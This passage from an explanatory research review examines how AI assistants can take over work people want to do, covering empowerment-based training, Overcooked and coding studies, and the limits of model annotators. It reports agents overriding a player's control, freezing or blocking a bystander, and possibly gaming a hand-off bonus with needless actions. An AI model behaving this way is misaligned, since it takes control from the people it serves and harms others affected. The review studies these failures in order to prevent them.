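| Appropriate reliance | Does the analyst accept good proposals and reject bad ones? | Log |
| Knowledge retention | Does the agent need fewer corrections in later sessions? | Log |
| Agency, trust and mental load | How does the analyst experience the work? | Questionnaire |

They tested the first four measures on almost 5,000 sessions with a simulated analyst and data from a semiconductor factory. Because they had programmed the analyst, they knew what each measure should show. For example, when they made the analyst more willing to accept proposals, the measure of reliance changed as expected. When the agent kept the analyst's judgments, the number of corrections needed fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth, but it didn't fall without them.

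This is good evidence that the four measures can detect differences in behaviour, but Li and Nakahara state that it doesn't show what the measures reveal about real analysts. The measures also require a reference answer for which charts are good, and the log doesn't contain one.

The efficiency measure has the same weakness as counting a player's actions in Minecraft. An agent that learns to arrange every chart correctly will need fewer corrections, but an analyst who enjoyed exploring the data will have less to do. Only the questionnaire could detect this, and the researchers did not test it because a simulated analyst has no experience to report.

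### What simulated users can test

Simulated users are more useful when the test includes what the person wants. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 model-written messages to AI assistants, 500 for each of six kinds of support for human agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning.

The learning test comes closest to takeover. In one example, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, but wants to work it out without the assistant explaining it directly. Another model scores the reply out of 10, deducting 7 points if the assistant gives the final answer and fewer for faults such as asking no guiding questions. The 20 assistants, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 30.5 percent. They typically gave a detailed explanation that ended with the answer.

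This is a fair test of whether an assistant respects an explicit wish, and researchers can easily repeat it with every new model. It can't show how often real students have that wish, or whether an assistant would notice it if the student started working through the problem without stating it. Each test also ends after one reply, so the simulated student can't object, give up or decide that they want the answer after all.

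Researchers could test annotators with simulated cooks, some programmed to prefer serving soup and others to prefer filling pots, much as Li and Nakahara used a simulated analyst to test their measures. If annotators couldn't tell from the recordings which task even these simple cooks preferred, their labels for real players would deserve little confidence.

### When a model does the labelling

Model annotators can be closer to the average human judgment than individual people are. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to score some of the same replies. The model o3 agreed with the average human score more (0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does) than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32). But for encouraging learning, agreement between o3 and people fell to 0.29. People and models may use different criteria for whether a reply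 leaves the thinking to the student.

Some reports of agreement between models and human raters are less impressive than they sound. Sharma and colleagues used a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, and found that over 95 percent of their model's ratings were within one level of a human rating. But a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

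Models can also have consistent biases. Hayati and colleagues had several models predict from recordings how satisfied the professionals had been with each step. The best predictions, from GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.38 with the actual ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted an average of 4.83 out of 5 for steps that people had rated 1, and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5. Used as an annotator, it would miss nearly all the steps that had gone badly.

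The choice of annotating model can also have a large effect. When models forecast whether people would adopt, modify or reject an output, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose "adopt" 83.8 percent of the time, while a Qwen model chose "modify" in 87.3 percent of cases. A researcher who changed annotating models between two studies could easily mistake the resulting difference for a change in the assistants.

Even a fairly accurate annotator can greatly overestimate how often a rare event occurs. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's steps are takeovers, and a model used as the annotator correctly flags 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other steps. In 10,000 steps, it flags 180 of the 200 takeovers and 490 other steps. The apparent takeover rate is 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate, and only about 27 percent of the flagged steps are real takeovers.

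Researchers can correct the total if they know both error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 percent. Estimating the detection rate requires checking steps that the model did not flag. The study of 20,574 coding sessions checked only a sample of the episodes its model had kept, which shows how many were genuine but not how many the model had missed. For takeover, the players themselves should help with the checking, because a human reader and a model can both miss a wish that the recording doesn't show.

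## Does training an assistant to increase human control prevent takeover?

Recordings often don't show what a person wants, so an assistant that has to infer it will sometimes be wrong. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training assistants to increase the person's empowerment rather than infer their goals. Empowerment measures how much someone's actions influence what happens later. If an assistant does the whole job whatever the person does, the person has no influence, so this training should discourage at least the most extreme takeovers.

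### A room with two doors

Suppose someone is in a room with two doors that lead to different places. They can try the left door, try the right door or stay where they are. If both doors are unlocked, the three actions have three different results. If the right door is locked, trying it has the same result as staying. If both are locked, the person stays in the room whatever they do.

Empowerment puts a number on this with mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another:

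I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the person's action and S is the state afterwards. H(S) is our uncertainty about the state before we know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Empowerment is the highest value of I(A; S) that the person could reach by changing how often they take each action. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. The person has 1.58 bits with both doors open, 1 bit with one open and 0 with both locked.

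A robot that unlocks the right-hand door raises the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, without needing to know where they want to go. A robot that always carries them through the left-hand door reduces their empowerment to 0.

### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied this idea to assistants and tested it with people. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could move the objects and let the person walk, or carry the person to the other end. Both solve the problem, but the person is passive in the second case.

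In a simulation, blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid, and an agent that didn't know the person's goal could move the blocks. Du and colleagues compared agents that inferred the goal with one that increased empowerment:

| Agent | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two possible goals, including the real one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chose between two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
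| Treated every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The agents that inferred goals sometimes put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no further information, and neither made progress. This resembles the problem with assistance games, where an assistant cannot learn a wish missing from its list. The agent that increased empowerment had no list to get wrong, but it helped more slowly.

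Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could replace the player's commands. It received a reward for landing between the flags, although its inputs did not include their location. One version also received a small bonus for an approximation of empowerment. To calculate this, the software simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the craft's final positions varied.

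Players landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the bonus and 17 percent without it. They also rated the version with the bonus higher for leaving them enough control (an average of 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot made the craft more stable but left them less control over the left and right thrusters.

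When the bonus for increasing the player's control was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which stopped the player from landing. This is probably because a hovering craft can reach many more positions than one that has landed.

### Following the person's lead

AvE's approximation works poorly in more complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a method that handles them better. It uses effective empowerment, the influence people have when they act as they usually do, instead of the most they could have:

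effective empowerment = Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the person's action at step t. The state s⁺ is chosen at random from later states, with nearer ones more likely, and γ is the discount factor.

To estimate how much a person's current action influences later states, the software learns to predict those states both with and without the action as an input. If knowing the action greatly improves the prediction, the action has a lot of influence. The assistant is rewarded based on the difference between the two predictions, so it learns to create situations in which the person's choices matter.

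The researchers tested the method in Overcooked with a simulated partner that imitated people. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the partner's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored best in all three kitchens. But the comparison left out an agent trained in the usual way to maximise the shared score, so it doesn't show how many points a designer would give up by switching to empowerment. The Coordination Ring score was also very low. If a soup was worth the usual 20 points, the pair served fewer than one soup every two episodes.

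One episode in that kitchen is more encouraging. The agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, even though a different pot was nearly full. An agent trained to serve soup quickly would have had good reason to finish filling the other pot. Myers and colleagues explain that their agent followed its partner's lead because this increased the effect of the partner's actions. But this is a single example with a simulated partner, and the method has not been tested with people.

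### A code assistant that stops early

Ellis and colleagues turned the idea into Empower, a training method for code assistants. They reason that anyone could predict the next words of boilerplate, so a programmer loses little influence over the program by leaving them to the assistant.

The training has four steps:

1. Take an existing program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each of the following tokens was, given the code before it.
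3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time, and keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The running product is 0.95 after one token, 0.855 after two and about 0.77 after three, so the assistant learns to suggest two tokens and stop.

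Ellis and colleagues describe this as completing text up to a decision point, but none of the three tokens in the example involves much of a decision. The product also falls over a series of fairly safe predictions, so the rule limits long suggestions as well as those that involve real choices.

The method learns from finished programs, so it needs no ratings from programmers. In the experiments, a language model wrote these programs as attempts at 4,138 competition problems. The same model then simulated the programmer in a test on 554 new problems. With one small Llama model as the assistant, the simulated programmer solved 17.6 percent of the problems after Empower training, compared with at most 7.0 percent with the other versions of the same assistant.

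Training for minimal edits limits how much of a programmer's existing code an assistant changes, while Empower limits how much new code it suggests. An assistant could be trained both ways.

### What 18 programmers preferred

Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Each person first worked on a programming problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

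| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| People who would more enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Seventeen of the 18 people also said they had to delete the Empower assistant's work less often.

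These results are good evidence that programmers preferred the assistant that suggested less, but weaker evidence that it left the right parts to them. Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, programmers deleted about 22 percent of the text they accepted from Empower and 16 percent from the untrained model. To test whether stopping at choices matters, the study would also have needed an assistant that made equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points.

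The assistant in this study also had a much looser threshold, about 0.06 compared with about 0.80 in the simulations. Participants in a pilot had tended to prefer the looser setting. If every token has a probability of 0.90, the stricter rule allows two tokens and the looser one allows 26. The looser rule can also continue through three choices between two equally likely options, because their combined probability is 0.125, so the assistant that people liked had learned to make some decisions for them.

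The questionnaire did not ask participants whether they would have liked to write any of the code themselves. They had also already worked on the problem alone, so by the time they used the assistants, they may have been less interested in writing the code and more interested in finishing it.

### Counting the programmer's writing as a cost

For the simulations, Ellis and colleagues introduced a score called the discounted pass rate. An incorrect program scores 0. The score for a correct program is:

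0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The tokens read are those the assistant suggests, and the tokens written are those the programmer types. Each one lowers the score, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. This is what a correct program of 200 tokens would score if the programmer accepted every suggestion:

| Who writes the program | Score |
|---|---|
| The programmer writes all of it | 0.905 |
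| Each writes half | 0.942 |
| The assistant writes all of it | 0.980 |

The score is a sensible measure of effort for someone who just wants a working program. It also penalises an assistant that makes many useless suggestions, because the programmer has to read them. But like the count of human actions in the Minecraft study, it treats everything the person does as effort to be reduced. An assistant would score best by writing the whole program correctly the first time.

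Empower did not train on this score, but a developer who used the score to choose between assistants could pick one that takes over more of the work.

### When the predictable step is the one they wanted

Empower's rule is attractive for code because boilerplate is often both predictable and dull. In other tasks, the most predictable step may be the one that the person has clearly decided to do. In Overcooked, for example, a player who carries a plate towards a pot is easy to predict. An agent that took over whatever was predictable would leave the player alone while their plans were unclear, then take the soup once they had set off to serve it. The movement that an annotator would label as showing the player's intention would also prompt the agent to act first.

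Ellis and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents that recognise when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. This could be useful for filling in forms or closing windows. A programmer can reject a suggestion before it changes anything, but an agent that acts automatically would remove that protection.

Effective empowerment has a related weakness. Suppose both doors are open and a person picks one each time. Someone who picks each door half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment. Someone who goes left nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and someone who always goes left has 0. All three could go through either door, but the measure is lowest for the person with the firmest preference.

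In the kitchen, a player who always serves a soup as soon as it is ready would have no effective empowerment at that moment, so an agent that took the soup would lose no reward for that step. The original measure, which AvE approximates, doesn't have this problem because it considers everything the person could do. A human model that combines players with different habits would be less predictable, so the agent might still learn to leave serving to the player. But this protection would depend on the agent's uncertainty about the player, and it could weaken as the model of that player improved.

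### Control without taking part

A person can also have full control over an outcome while doing almost none of the work. Suppose a player chooses onion or tomato soup by pressing one of two keys, and the agent cooks and serves it. If we measure only the player's influence over which soup arrives, they have 1 bit, the same as if they had cooked it themselves. This measure misses the loss to a player who wanted to cook and now only chooses the ingredient.

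We could instead measure the player's influence over everything in the kitchen, including where they stand and what they carry. Cooking the soup would then count for more than pressing a key, but so would many things that nobody cares about. Suppose an agent can give the player either the choice of whether to serve a soup or control of eight light switches. The choice about the soup has two possible results (1 bit), while the switches have 256 combinations (8 bits), so an agent that maximised empowerment would give the player the switches.

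*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant that maximises empowerment can prefer to give a person wide influence over irrelevant things, even when it could have let them achieve every goal they might have. A similar problem arises in code, where a variable name can be hard to predict and affects the later text each time it appears, but usually makes no difference to what the program does.

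They compare empowerment with a measure called individual power, which starts from a list of goals the person might have:

individual power = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

Each C is the probability that the person would achieve one of the goals if they tried, with an optional discount for goals that take longer. ζ is at least 1, and higher values give more weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. The light switches would add nothing to this measure unless one of the goals involved them.

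This could help prevent takeover because a goal can describe how something happens as well as the final result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of eating an apple after finishing a coffee. A designer could similarly include "the player serves the soup" as a goal, provided the record of the game shows who served it. An agent that always served first would then reduce the player's individual power.

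However, somebody has to put that goal on the list, a step that designers of assistance games usually leave out. The measure also adds up all the goals regardless of which one the person has, so an agent could make serving harder if this made enough other goals easier. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

Maximising a person's options can also conflict with their goals, because achieving a goal sometimes reduces their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after deciding to have a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. Similarly, serving the last soup in Overcooked ends the player's chance to do anything else with it, but serving it may be what they were looking forward to.

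### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant may serve only one of several people who share a kitchen, office or software project. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to the others. They simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a small grid. Each time the user or the bystander reached their goal, they earned a point and a new goal appeared elsewhere. Boxes could block their way.

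The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal. They checked whether the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows, for each type of assistant, how often this happened in 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
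|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The bystander kept trying and failing to reach it, so they lost points as well as influence. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that would not have helped the user.

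Empowerment was still the safer objective when the assistant had more freedom to act. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The percentages show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The simulated bystanders also could not change their behaviour in response.

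One possible remedy is joint empowerment, which adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where empowering only the user had reduced the bystander's influence. It increased the bystander's influence in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also significantly reduced the number of points the user earned.

The experiment gave the two people equal weight, but no weighting is obviously correct. If two people share a kitchen and both want to serve the only soup, an assistant that helps one will disappoint the other. An assistant that maximises their combined influence also cannot detect which of them cares more about serving.

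### A bonus for useful hand-offs

Biswas and colleagues tried a different approach, rewarding cooperation directly. They added a bonus for constructive interdependence, in which one player's action makes the other's possible and the result contributes to a served soup:

reward = task reward + 0.3 × reward for useful hand-offs

Agents were trained with three existing methods (FCP, MEP and HSP), with and without the bonus, for five million time steps each. Useful hand-offs increased steadily during training with the bonus and hardly changed without it. The task score was about the same either way.

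Biswas and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They report how the agents developed during training, but not how the newly trained agents played with people. The results show that a designer can encourage hand-offs without losing many points, which helps if the problem is an agent that ignores onions on the counter. The experiments don't show whether people would get to do more of what they want.

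An agent might also learn to collect the bonus through needless hand-offs. The definition prevents the simplest version, in which two players pass an onion back and forth, because a hand-off doesn't count if the object returns to a player in the same state.

But the definition doesn't require a hand-off to save any time. An agent holding an onion beside a pot could put the onion on the counter for the player to add, and this would count once the soup was served. The plate could also change hands twice, once empty and once filled, because filling it changes its state. With three onions, one soup could involve five hand-offs. If each counts as 1 in the formula, they add 1.5 points to a soup worth 20.

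At this weight, the bonus for a needless hand-off would often not make up for the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, delivering an otherwise immediate soup one step late loses 0.2 points and two steps late loses about 0.4, so a hand-off that earns 0.3 justifies a delay of one step but not two. But when the pots are already full, the players have time to spare, and passing a plate back and forth before it is filled might delay nothing. A larger bonus would justify longer delays. The stable task scores suggest that any needless hand-offs did not reduce performance much, but they can't rule them out. Researchers could check by counting how many of the additional hand-offs got a soup served sooner.

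The bonus also doesn't distinguish between giving someone a job and taking it from them. The agent can earn it by leaving a plate for a player who wants to serve, or by picking up the player's plate and serving the soup itself. The delivery setting that McDonald and Gonzalez gave their players makes this distinction by changing the agent's reward according to who serves. In the two kitchen rounds with identical scores, the agent would get a hand-off bonus of 0.3 for the plate whether the player had asked it to serve or was still reaching for the plate.
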